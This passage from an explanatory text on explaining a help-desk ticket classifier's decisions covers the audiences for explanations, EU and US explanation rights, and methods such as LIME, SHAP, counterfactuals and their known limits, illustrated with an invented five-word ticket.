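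**The auditor** has to judge whether the system is sound, and needs the most detail. Financial institutions interviewed by Bhatt and colleagues wanted to change inputs slightly and see how much the outputs changed, because an unexpectedly large change can indicate an unstable model. The invented ticket would attract an auditor's attention because removing one word changes which team it goes to. The auditor would also need a record of the exact text and the classifier version that processed it, which the maintainers have to save when the ticket is classified.

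In *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2026), a consultant who certifies AI systems described a similar range. The customer at the end of the process might read "no, because your balance is too low", while developers or auditors need increasingly technical explanations as they trace the decision back through earlier steps.

People who are good with numbers may still be unable to use a technical explanation. Another of the twenty finance professionals in that study had shown a bank's business team plots made with SHAP, a common method of computing contributions. The team could not understand them because it was "so used to the regression coefficients", the weights of an older kind of statistical model. A company should look at the reports its readers already use before designing anything new.

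### Who receives explanations in practice

In 2020, explanations mostly went to the people who built the models. Bhatt and colleagues spoke to about twenty data scientists whose organisations did not use explanation tools and about thirty people from organisations that had used them or advised others. The people reading the explanations were overwhelmingly machine-learning engineers and data scientists checking a model before its release. Of the eight uses the study lists in detail, five served engineers, three served loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators, and none served customers.

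The interviews suggest why. Explanations often contradicted what experts understood, partly because models pick up patterns that aren't causal. Such a contradiction can help an engineer find a fault but is of little use to a customer. Some explanations took too long to compute while a user waited, and others risked exposing private data. Many organisations also had no method for deciding why they wanted an explanation.

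*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a later review of research on companies, reports that practitioners increasingly adapt the output of SHAP and LIME to show what matters most to their stakeholders. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods. When asked whom their explanations were for, 62% named machine-learning specialists, 50% named experts in other fields and 29% named non-experts (respondents could choose several groups). But 71% of the respondents worked in universities, and explanations do not always reach the people they are meant for. Only four of the 34 had run a user study to check whether their explanations were correct, while 15 had found it hard to understand the results or explain them to end users.

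People who explain language-processing models, the models closest to a ticket classifier, report similar problems. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 practitioners and researchers, held between December 2023 and September 2024. Eleven considered the available methods insufficient for their goals. One of the main problems was that explanations they understood could be unclear to a client or project partner.

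None of the nine news organisations in the study by Kareem and colleagues explicitly reported using explanation algorithms, although one interviewee thought the engineers there "probably use everything". Three had dashboards on which engineers could show editors what the recommender was doing. At one of the three, the dashboard helped editors, who are non-technical stakeholders, spot unsuitable pairings of articles without a formal explanation method.

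So the position of 2020 has softened, but nobody has shown that it has reversed. The studies cover different industries and questions, so they can't be used to calculate how fast things have changed. For a company with a ticket classifier, the risk is still that its engineers will produce explanations they find useful and assume that the receiving teams will too.

### When the law decides what to explain

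If a decision concerns a person, the law may determine what the explanation must include. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It also entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what this phrase means. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received even suggested that her credit was good.

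The Court held on 27 February 2025 that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. She must be able to understand which data the firm used and how. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. For a credit profile, a national court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. The explanation must therefore answer "what drove the decision?", and it may do so by answering "what would have changed it?" The explanation is meant to let people contest the decision, and the GDPR also gives them a right to human intervention for this purpose. A firm that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see.

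Article 86 of the EU AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, adds a right to an explanation from whoever uses a "high-risk" system to reach a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. A person who considers that such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR provision, this right also covers decisions in which a human made the final choice.

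As of December 2026, Article 86 appears to apply, but invoking it may achieve little until December 2027. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a copy of the amended text, gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. But the article depends on the category of high-risk systems, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules that define this category. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027.

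The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive goes further for people who find work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders. They can demand an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and the platform must name a contact person who can discuss the facts and reasons with them. If the platform suspends an account or refuses payment, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Workers can also ask for a review and must receive an answer within two weeks. Of these laws, the directive comes closest to answering "who will fix it?". Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn it into national law, so a worker's rights may still depend on whether their country met the deadline.

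In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle people to the specific principal reasons when a lender turns them down. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score, but it need not say what would have changed the decision.

A dispute between Mobile and Loans normally falls outside all these rules. The ticket may contain a customer's personal data, but sending it to one team instead of another has no legal or similarly significant effect on the customer, and the teams are not asking about decisions made about them as individuals. That could change if the company used a classifier to assign work to individual employees based on their behaviour or personal traits, which the AI Act lists as a high-risk use.

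## Computing which words or inputs drove the decision

Explaining which words drove a decision requires a number for how much each word in the ticket contributed to the classifier's score. If the score is a sum of one value per word, the classifier has already computed these numbers. If one word changes the effect of another, some method has to divide their combined effect between them, and different methods can divide it differently for the same ticket.

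### Reading the numbers from a linear classifier

To explain why the invented ticket went to Mobile, the program only has to keep the contributions after adding them up, sort them by size and print the largest: "mobile" at +1.2, "screen" at +0.6 and "loan" at −0.5.

IssueTAG uses a linear support vector classifier, which is trained to find the widest possible gap between categories. Although its score is a sum over words, Aktas and Yilmaz call it not human-readable and explain its decisions with LIME, a method that needs no access to the weights. That is true of the whole model, but a person can read the few word contributions behind one ticket. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, offer a better test, which is how many inputs contribute significantly to a prediction. They argue that no user can be expected to understand a prediction with hundreds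 or thousands of such inputs, even if every weight is shown; a short fault report has far fewer.

LIME would still work if Softtech replaced the linear classifier with another type. But while the classifier stays linear, reading its weights directly is exact and takes almost no computation.

A word's contribution is how much it added to the score. In systems that rescale documents, subtracting that amount does not give the exact score the document would get without the word. To see what would happen without "screen", a reader can delete the word and run the classifier again.

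### When a readable model is enough

Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." People usually choose a complicated model for its accuracy, but at IsBank the simple linear classifier assigned 80% of the test tickets correctly, while a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees, assigned only 65% correctly.

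A single decision tree is also readable, since it is a series of yes-or-no questions, but it got 63% right in the same test. At IsBank's volume, choosing the tree over the linear classifier would have caused roughly 65 more misassignments a day. So a company that wants a readable model should try several kinds before concluding that readability reduces accuracy.

The inputs also have to mean something to the reader, as words do. Many newer classifiers first turn a text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A linear classifier can weight and add up these numbers as easily as it can words, but nobody at Mobile could use the information that the 212th number raised the score by 0.4.

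Even in a readable model with words as inputs, if two words nearly always occur together, training can divide the weight between them in several ways that fit the past tickets about equally well. The program will print an exact contribution for each word, but these numbers might have been quite different if the model had been trained again.

### LIME step by step

LIME is short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It fits a surrogate model, which is a simple model that imitates a complicated one near a single case. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME only needs to run the classifier, not to look inside it. For a text, it works as follows:

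1. Draw a random number between one and the number of distinct words in the text, and delete that many words, also chosen at random. Repeat this 5,000 times (the default).
2. Run the classifier on each shortened version and record its output.
3. Give each version a weight according to how close it is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from which words are present, using at most K words.

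The closeness weight depends only on the share of words that remain:

weight = exp(−(1 − √share)² / (2ν²))

The bandwidth ν, 0.25 by default, controls how fast the weight falls as more words are removed. The table shows the invented ticket and five of its shortened versions. The standard formula 1 / (1 + exp(Loans' score − Mobile's score)) converts the gap between the two teams' scores into the probability.

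| Words left | Words deleted | Weight | Mobile's score | Probability of Mobile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| loan payment error mobile screen | 0 | 1.00 | 1.2 | 0.55 |
| loan payment error mobile | 1 | 0.91 | 0.6 | 0.38 |
| payment mobile screen | 2 | 0.67 | 1.7 | 0.89 |
| loan payment error | 2 | 0.67 | −0.6 | 0.11 |
| error screen | 3 | 0.34 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| loan | 4 | 0.09 | −0.7 | 0.13 |

Ribeiro and colleagues write the last step as a minimisation. Here f(z) is the classifier's output for version z, g(z) is the surrogate's prediction and π(z) is the weight:

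explanation = the g that minimises [ sum over all z of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² ] + Ω(g)

The first part penalises differences between the surrogate and the classifier, with a heavier penalty for versions close to the original ticket. The second part, Ω, penalises complexity. For text, it is zero if the surrogate uses K words or fewer and infinite otherwise. Searching every possible set of K words would take too long, so LIME first picks K words with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fits the surrogate using only those words.

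IssueTAG uses K = 6, the largest number of words Aktas and Yilmaz thought a reader could reason about efficiently. They chose it by judgement and did not compare it with four or ten. With K = 3, LIME would list "mobile", "screen" and "loan" for Mobile's score, and those three words account for nearly all of it. On a ticket where twenty words each contributed a little, a list of six could leave out most of what produced the score.

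### Which output to explain

If LIME explains Mobile's score and is allowed to use all five words, it recovers the contributions of +1.2, +0.6, −0.5, +0.1 and 0, because the score is a sum and a linear surrogate can match it exactly. In practice, LIME usually explains the probability of a category. Fitting the surrogate to that probability for all possible versions of the ticket, with the default weights, gives "loan" −0.38, "mobile" +0.31 and "screen" +0.13, so "loan" moves from third to first in size.

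Both lists are correct. Mobile's score depends only on the weights for Mobile, but its probability also depends on the score for Loans, which "loan" raised a great deal. A company therefore has to know whether its software explains the score or the probability before anyone turns the list into a sentence.

LIME also explains each category separately. For one IsBank ticket assigned to the wrong team, the word "telegram", a term used when creating credit accounts, had a large negative weight for that team. The same word had the largest positive weight for the correct team, which ranked second. An explanation of the chosen team alone would have shown that the word counted against that team, but not that it favored the correct one.

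### What LIME can find, and how well it fits

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94% of the test posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. Nobody would have discovered this from the accuracy figure. A help desk classifier would have a similar problem if it routed tickets by the signature of the clerk who wrote them.

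The method is fast enough to use in a working system. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a 1,000-tree random forest in under three seconds on a laptop.

A linear surrogate cannot imitate a classifier whose output is strongly nonlinear even among close versions of the text. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring how closely the surrogate matches the classifier on the sampled versions and showing the result to the user. For the full text of the invented ticket, the surrogate for the probability predicts 0.52 and the classifier outputs 0.55, which is close enough to use the surrogate's list of words. If the surrogate had predicted 0.30, the list would not explain this classifier's decision.

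### What theory adds about LIME on text

Until *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020), nobody had proved that LIME gives sensible answers for text, even when the right answer is obvious. Mardaoui and Garreau showed that LIME's coefficients settle around fixed values as the number of sampled versions of the text grows, and they gave a formula for these values.

For a linear classifier on tf-idf values, the formula reduces to something simple:

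LIME's coefficient ≈ 1.36 × the classifier's weight × the word's tf-idf value

Apart from the factor of 1.36, this is the contribution anyone could have read from the classifier. The factor arises because Mardaoui and Garreau assume rescaled tf-idf values, which rise for the remaining words when LIME deletes others. It is the same for every word, so the words' ranking and signs stay correct. The derivation assumes that no single word makes up much of the document and that the bandwidth is very large. With default settings, 100 runs on a 29-word document still agreed closely with the derived result.

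That result is reassuring about IssueTAG, though the analysis doesn't cover the selection of K words. It also suggests that, for a linear classifier, LIME runs thousands of classifications to get a result that a short multiplication would give.

Mardaoui and Garreau also tested LIME on small decision trees that check for particular words. One tree returns yes if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". LIME gave large coefficients to these three words and values near zero to the rest. They also proved that the explanation of two models added together is the sum of their explanations, which helps with classifiers built from many small parts.

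A weakness of LIME is that changing the bandwidth can reverse the sign of a word's coefficient. In one example, the coefficient for "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth and consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects. Their guarantee is very loose. The number of samples it requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and with exp(10/ν²), where ν is the bandwidth. At the default bandwidth, the exponential alone is a number with 70 digits. LIME behaved well in their experiments with 5,000 samples, but the theorem does not explain why so few were enough.

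### When two words work together

Suppose the classifier is more complicated. "Mobile" still adds 1.2 to Mobile's score on its own, but the other 0.6 is now added only when "mobile" and "screen" occur together. "Screen" alone adds nothing. The full ticket still scores 1.2, and the two words together still add 1.8, but it is no longer obvious how to divide that 1.8 between them.

Deleting one word at a time gives a poor answer because it counts shared effects twice. Removing "mobile" lowers the score by 1.8, which is 1.2 for the word itself plus the 0.6 that "mobile" and "screen" add only when both are present. Removing "screen" lowers the score by the same shared 0.6. The two drops add up to 2.4, but the words together contribute only 1.8.

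Shapley values avoid this. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in the early 1950s to divide the winnings of a game among players who had cooperated. Applied to a ticket, the idea is to add its words one by one in every possible order, note how much the score changes when each word arrives, and average the changes. Only two orders matter here:

- If "mobile" comes first, it adds 1.2, and "screen" then adds 0.6.
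- If "screen" comes first, it adds 0, and "mobile" then adds 1.8.

The average is 1.5 for "mobile" and 0.3 for "screen", which add up to 1.8. The general formula does the same for any number of inputs. F is the set of all inputs, S is a set that does not include input i, and v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S are present:

φ(i) = sum over all S of [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

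The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. The second is the change when i is added to S.

Lundberg and Lee unified Shapley values, LIME and several other methods under the name SHAP. They list three properties. Local accuracy means that the contributions and the base value add up to the model's output. Missingness means that an absent input has a contribution of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that an input matters at least as much as before, whatever other inputs are present, its contribution does not fall. Among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values have all three properties.

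The next table compares four ways of dividing the credit in this variant. The LIME figures use the default weights and all possible versions of the ticket. The last column adds the contributions of the other words and the starting value, so the total should be 1.2 if the method adds up correctly.

| Method | mobile | screen | Total for Mobile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one word to an empty ticket | 1.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
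| Delete one word from the full ticket | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| LIME | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Shapley values | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

All four rank "mobile" above "screen". On a longer ticket with several such pairs, they could easily disagree about the order too.

LIME and SHAP are more closely related than they appear in the table. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if it uses different closeness weights, and they call this version Kernel SHAP. For a five-word ticket, these weights are 0.2 for versions with one or four words deleted and 0.067 for versions with two or three deleted. An almost empty ticket therefore gets the same weight as an almost complete one, whereas LIME gives it almost no weight. The full and empty tickets get infinite weight, which forces the contributions to add up to the difference between their scores.

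Five words have only 32 subsets, so a program can compute exact Shapley values for the invented ticket almost instantly, but thirty words have more than a billion subsets. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general. This means that no known method stays fast for every model as the number of inputs grows, so software samples subsets or uses shortcuts for particular types of model.

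SHAP values add up correctly, which helps whoever checks the calculation but may do little for the reader. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) found no significant gain in accuracy when they gave SHAP values to language models standing in for lay readers.

### What the contributions are measured against

Every contribution compares the case with something, which researchers call the baseline. So far the baseline has been a ticket with no words. SHAP more often uses the average of past cases. For a linear model with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee give the contribution as:

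φ(i) = weight(i) × (value(i) − average value(i))

In the invented ticket, "mobile" has a weight of 0.6 and a value of 2.0. It occurs in one past ticket in a hundred, so its average value is 0.02 and its contribution is 0.6 × (2.0 − 0.02), or about 1.19. This is almost the same as the 1.2 we get with a baseline of zero, and the choice of baseline hardly matters for any rare word.

The contributions change a lot if the software takes its average from Mobile's own past tickets. If half of them contain "mobile", the average value is 1.0 and the word's contribution falls to 0.6. The word "app" would get a negative contribution because Mobile's tickets usually contain it and this one doesn't. These figures show how this ticket differs from the ones Mobile normally gets, which is a legitimate thing to ask, but they would baffle a team lead who wanted to know why the ticket arrived.

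With numerical inputs, the choice of baseline can even reverse the sign of an input's Shapley value. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the example of a model that subtracts the square of its second input from its first. If the second input is 4, raising it slightly always lowers the output. When the background cases are spread evenly from 2 to 5, the average square is 13 and the Shapley value is 13 − 16 = −3. When they are spread evenly from 2 to 8, the average square is 28 and the value is 28 − 16 = +12. A flagged customer who took "+12" as a reason to increase that input would make their position worse.

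The easiest way to check whether the choice of baseline matters is to compute the contributions against two or three sensible baselines. The choice matters for this case only if the words with the largest contributions change, and the explanation then has to include the baseline used.

### Words that occur together and texts nobody would write

Computing a word's contribution requires defining what it means for the word to be absent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes two common approaches. One replaces the absent inputs with values from other cases, regardless of the remaining inputs. The other averages over past cases that share the remaining inputs. The two approaches agree only if the inputs are statistically independent, which words in a ticket rarely are.

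Suppose a classifier gave 1.8 points for "mobile" and none for "screen", and every past ticket contained either both words or neither. If the program averaged over similar past cases, it would credit each word with about 0.9 points, because tickets with "screen" score just as high as tickets with "mobile". The reader would wrongly conclude that "screen" affected the score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing that this version of SHAP can give large contributions to completely irrelevant inputs.

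The other approach would correctly give "mobile" 1.8 and "screen" 0, but it has to run the classifier on tickets that contain "mobile" without "screen", and this archive has none. LIME has the same problem. No customer reports "error screen", and a classifier that never saw such a text in training may respond to it in ways that have nothing to do with real tickets. This can affect any classifier that takes word order and context into account, but not a bag-of-words classifier that just adds contributions.

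One check is to have a clerk rewrite the ticket without the word, for example as "loan payment error in the app", and compare the new score with the score from simply deleting the word. If the two changes move the score in opposite directions, the text left after the deletion was probably too unusual for the classifier to score reliably. Another check is to find pairs of words that nearly always appear together in the archive and treat each pair as a single input.

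### Testing an explanation by deletion

A company can test whether the highlighted words drove the score by deleting them and running the classifier again. In the original linear example, the explanation for Mobile lists "mobile" and "screen". Deleting both lowers the score from 1.2 to −0.6, exactly the 1.8 drop that their contributions predict. Deleting two random words lowers it by 0.56 on average. An explanation based on "payment" would fail this test, since deleting that word lowers the score only to 1.1.

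On a single ticket, deleting the top two words can cause a larger drop than deleting a random pair just by chance, so the test needs a few hundred tickets. For each ticket, the maintainers compare the drop after deleting the top words with the drop after deleting the same number of random words. They should also count how often the deletion sends a ticket to a different team, as removing "screen" does in the invented example, because the receiving team cares about where tickets go.

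Failing the test doesn't always mean the explanation is faulty. In the variant where the two words work together, the Shapley value of "screen" is 0.3, but deleting the word lowers the score by 0.6. The value is a correct share of the credit, but most readers will probably take it as a forecast of what happens without the word, which would be wrong. A large gap between the two figures is a good sign that words depend on each other in a way that a single number per word doesn't show.

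### Testing an explanation by repetition

LIME samples at random, so two runs on the same ticket can give different explanations. Runs agree for the simple linear score because the surrogate fits every sample perfectly, as long as the samples are varied enough to separate the words. Differences between runs therefore show that the surrogate is only approximate.

In the variant, LIME's figures would typically vary from run to run by about 0.005 with 5,000 samples and about 0.05 with 50. A variation of 0.05 is harmless for "mobile" at 1.6 and "screen" at 0.4, but "payment", at 0.07, could come out negative in some runs and positive in others. If the explanation listed four words, one reader might see "payment" as a reason for the assignment while another saw it as a reason against.

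To run the test, the maintainers explain the same ticket ten times, each with a different random seed, and keep only the words that appear in every list with the same sign. If too few words remain, they should increase the number of samples. The test takes little effort, and a company should run it before showing anyone an explanation, because a team lead who gets two different reasons for one ticket will not trust either.

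Repeating a LIME run cannot detect every fault. If the bandwidth stayed the same, LIME would give "came" the same sign a hundred times, whether or not that sign was correct. The maintainers therefore also need to repeat the run with different bandwidths, such as half and twice the default.

Another form of repetition is to explain the same prediction with different methods. According to Sarpong and Commey, an earlier study of six methods on four tasks found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The tests above can sometimes show which method suits the question. But the methods often disagree because they measure different things, and then no test can show which one is best.

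### A deciding input with a score of zero

An input with a low contribution can still have mattered a great deal, though readers can easily assume it didn't. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) shows this with a model that has two inputs, each 0 or 1. If the first input is 1, the output is always 1. If the first input is 0, the output is −0.5 when the second is 0 and 1.5 when the second is 1.

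When both inputs are 1, the first input alone guarantees the output, but SHAP gives it a score of 0 and gives the second input, which makes no difference in this case, a score of 0.25. SHAP starts from the average output over all four combinations, 0.75. Learning the first input raises the expected output to 1, a change of +0.25. If the second input is already known, the expected output is 1.25, and learning the first lowers it to 1, a change of −0.25. The first input's score is the average of these two changes, which is 0.

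*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that the input with the largest SHAP score can be irrelevant, meaning that it belongs to no minimal set of inputs that guarantees the prediction.

Létoffé and colleagues attribute these results to the quantity that SHAP averages, the expected output v(S) when only the inputs in S are known, rather than to Shapley's method of averaging. *The Explanation Game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion. Their remedy keeps Shapley's formula but replaces v(S) with a quantity derived from whether the inputs in S are enough to guarantee the prediction. In the example, the first input would then get all the credit. A linear ticket classifier doesn't produce such cancellations, because a word changes the score by the same amount whatever else is known. For a more complicated classifier, a SHAP value near zero isn't enough reason to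 tell a team that a word played no part.

### Formal limits

Bilodeau and colleagues asked more generally whether a user can infer from contributions how a model would respond to a change in the input. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its contributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline. It is linear if, for a model that only adds up separate effects, each input gets the contribution it would have on its own. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method common for neural networks.

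Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for sufficiently flexible models, no rule based only on such contributions can be sure of beating random guessing at whether raising an input slightly would raise or lower the output. Their proof keeps the model's behaviour near the case fixed and changes it far away, where the baseline lies, to give the contribution any chosen value. Two models can therefore have the same contribution for an input but respond in opposite ways when it is raised slightly.

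The theorem concerns the worst case, so it might matter little for models that people train. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and two methods that measure how the output responds to tiny changes did much better on some of the tables of numbers, but every method did about as well as guessing on images.

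Bilodeau and colleagues showed that we cannot reliably infer a model's behaviour from the contributions. Later papers sometimes misstate this result. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) summarises it as proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both.

The result is less worrying for a ticket classifier than it sounds. It doesn't apply to linear models, where the contributions do reveal the model's behaviour. The proof also assumes inputs that can take more than a few values, whereas a word is often either present or absent. Most importantly, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend settling the question by running the model on changed inputs. This takes about 20,000 runs in their example with ten pixels of a watermark, but for the invented ticket, five runs show what happens without each word.

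### Replies to the impossibility results

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) argue in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that the usual requirements for an attribution method are too restrictive. They prove that completeness, linearity and the rule that an input with no effect gets no credit together allow only one answer for a linear model, which is each input's weight times its difference from the baseline. For smooth models that are nearly linear, any method that meets these requirements must give nearly the same answer, provided its results don't change sharply when the model changes slightly. They propose keeping only linearity and building explanations up from very simple models whose explanations are easy to agree on. This gives designers more freedom, but they must then defend the explanations they chose for the simple models.

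*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) makes the more practical suggestion of scoring groups of inputs. It shows that single-input contributions can fail even for simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and that contributions for whole groups can succeed. In the variant of the invented ticket, the methods divide 1.8 points differently between "mobile" and "screen". Treating the two words as one unit removes the need to divide the points, and "mobile screen: +1.8" is probably easier to read, but somebody still has to decide which words belong together.

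Sarpong and Commey accept that all methods rely on assumptions, and they ask researchers to report them using a checklist they provide. For a company, this would mean storing settings such as the baseline and the number of samples with each explanation. These settings are useful to an auditor who wants to reproduce an explanation, but not to a clerk.

### Different reasons after retraining

Even a method that describes each model perfectly can give different reasons after the model is retrained. Caraker and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable across retraining and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair. If two inputs carry much the same information, training can produce one good model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. A faithful ranking of the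 two would have to change from one model to the other, so it could not be stable.

In a survey of 77 public datasets, rankings of the most important inputs were unstable in 68%. The survey gives the example of a credit model that uses income and the debt-to-income ratio, which are closely related. Across 20 rounds of training on the same data, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half. These rankings describe a model's overall behaviour, so the figures do not apply directly to single decisions. But an input's contribution to the decision on one ticket depends on the same model weights, and it can shift for the same reason.

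IssueTAG learns from new tickets every month. If "mobile" and "screen" usually occur together, the Mobile team might be told in March that "mobile" decided an assignment and in April that "screen" decided a nearly identical one. The maintainers can find out how likely this is by training the classifier several times on different random samples of past tickets and comparing each word's contribution.

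Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the contributions over at least 25 models and reporting a tie where the order of two inputs keeps changing. IssueTAG takes just under eight minutes to train, so training 25 models would take a little over three hours. The average would be stable, but it would not describe the model that assigned the ticket. Linear classifiers avoid this problem because the average of 25 linear classifiers with the same inputs is also a linear classifier. The company could route tickets with the averaged weights and read the contributions directly from them.

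## Explaining by contrast, by rule or by a similar past case

An engineer on the Mobile team can learn why the ticket arrived without seeing any scores. The program can compare Mobile with another team, identify a small change that would have sent the ticket elsewhere, state a rule that the ticket satisfies, or show a similar ticket that somebody has already resolved. These explanations are easier to read than a list of contributions, but they leave out more, and they can give quite different impressions of the same decision.

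### Comparing two teams

People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, and they accept one or two causes out of many. McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, cite these findings from psychology as a motive for contrastive explanations, which compare the actual result with an alternative. With a linear classifier, this only requires subtracting each word's contribution to the alternative team's score from its contribution to the chosen team's score.

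| Input | Mobile | Loans | Mobile minus Loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| mobile | +1.2 | −0.4 | +1.6 |
| screen | +0.6 | −0.1 | +0.7 |
| payment | +0.1 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| loan | −0.5 | +1.4 | −1.9 |
| starting value | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1.2** | **1.0** | **+0.2** |

Without the numbers, this becomes "'mobile' and 'screen' pointed to your team slightly more strongly than 'loan' and 'payment' pointed to Loans".

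The starting values cancel out here, but in a real system, a team that receives many tickets will often start with a higher value. On a ticket this close, that could decide the assignment. The true explanation would then be that Mobile gets more tickets than Loans, which a list of words can't show.

### The smallest change that sends the ticket elsewhere

A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a rejected applicant who learns that $5,000 more income would have secured the loan. They write the search as an optimisation problem, in which x is the original input, c is a changed version and d measures the distance between them:

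minimise d(x, c) such that classifier(c) ≠ classifier(x)

This condition is too weak when there are dozens of teams, because the smallest change might send the ticket to a third team that can't resolve it either. McAleese and Keane's version of the problem therefore specifies the new category in advance.

Deleting "screen" from the invented ticket sends it to Loans by 1.1 to 0.6, and deleting "mobile" sends it there by 1.4 to 0. Each change removes one six-letter word, so the two are the same size whether measured in words or letters. The program has to pick one or show both.

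Martens and Provost introduced this kind of explanation for documents in 2014. They look for an irreducible set of words, which *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* (2020) defines as a set whose removal changes the category, while removing only part of it does not. The search is short for linear models. According to *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), ranking the words by weight times value and deleting them from the top until the category changes gives a set of the smallest possible size. On the invented ticket, the program would delete only "mobile".

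Deleting one word is often not enough to change a classifier's decision. *Double Trouble* (2021) gives the example of a film review, "Enormously entertaining for moviegoers of any age", that a neural classifier rates as positive with a confidence of 1.0 whichever word is deleted.

Clerks should keep true details in a ticket, so adding a word may be better than deleting one. If the clerk had written "loan payment error on mobile loan screen", the second "loan" would have lowered Mobile's score by another 0.5 and raised Loans's score by 1.4, and Loans would have won by 2.4 to 0.7. The new text keeps every fact and reads naturally, but methods that only remove words, like those in *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019), could not find it.

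### Keeping the change realistic

The optimisation can produce a change that nobody could make, or text that doesn't make sense. One organisation in Bhatt and colleagues' interviews wanted to tell people how to correct errors in their applications for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. To avoid impossible suggestions, it used past data to guide the search and let experts specify constraints. A help desk could set a similar constraint by allowing clerks to add product names but not remove facts.

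More elaborate methods replace words or rewrite the whole text. McAleese and Keane compared five of them on a two-category neural classifier, checking whether the edits changed the category, left most of the text intact and sounded natural. CLOSS, which uses the classifier's internal calculations to choose replacement words, changed the category for 96% of film reviews and 99% of question-and-answer pairs. The simpler version of FIZLE, which asks GPT-4 Turbo for an edit, wrote more natural text but changed the category for 88% of the reviews and only 42% of the pairs. A newer language model might do better, but it would still have to guess which edits change the classifier's decision.

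In *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), the classifier checks each text the language model rewrites. If the category has not changed, the language model tries again with feedback, such as the classifier's confidence or the words that mattered most. On news articles in four topics, this method changed the assigned topic in 73–98% of cases, compared with 16–64% for older methods.

However, the rewritten articles differed greatly from the originals. In the setup that reached 98%, their average similarity to the originals was 0.46, where 1 means the same content. With film reviews, the same setup changed every rating at a similarity of 0.90. Reviews need smaller edits because one word can turn praise into criticism, whereas turning a sports report into business news takes a new article. Routing tickets is more like sorting news, so explanations of what would have sent a ticket to another team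 will often be long or strange unless the ticket is close to the border between two teams, as the invented one is.

Researchers still call these edits "minimal". *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses the word for edits that preserve much of the original text and makes clear that a smaller edit might exist.

### A rule that almost guarantees the outcome

A counterfactual names words that the decision could not do without. A rule names words that were enough for it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, call such a rule an anchor if the classifier almost always gives the same answer when the words in the rule stay and the rest of the text varies:

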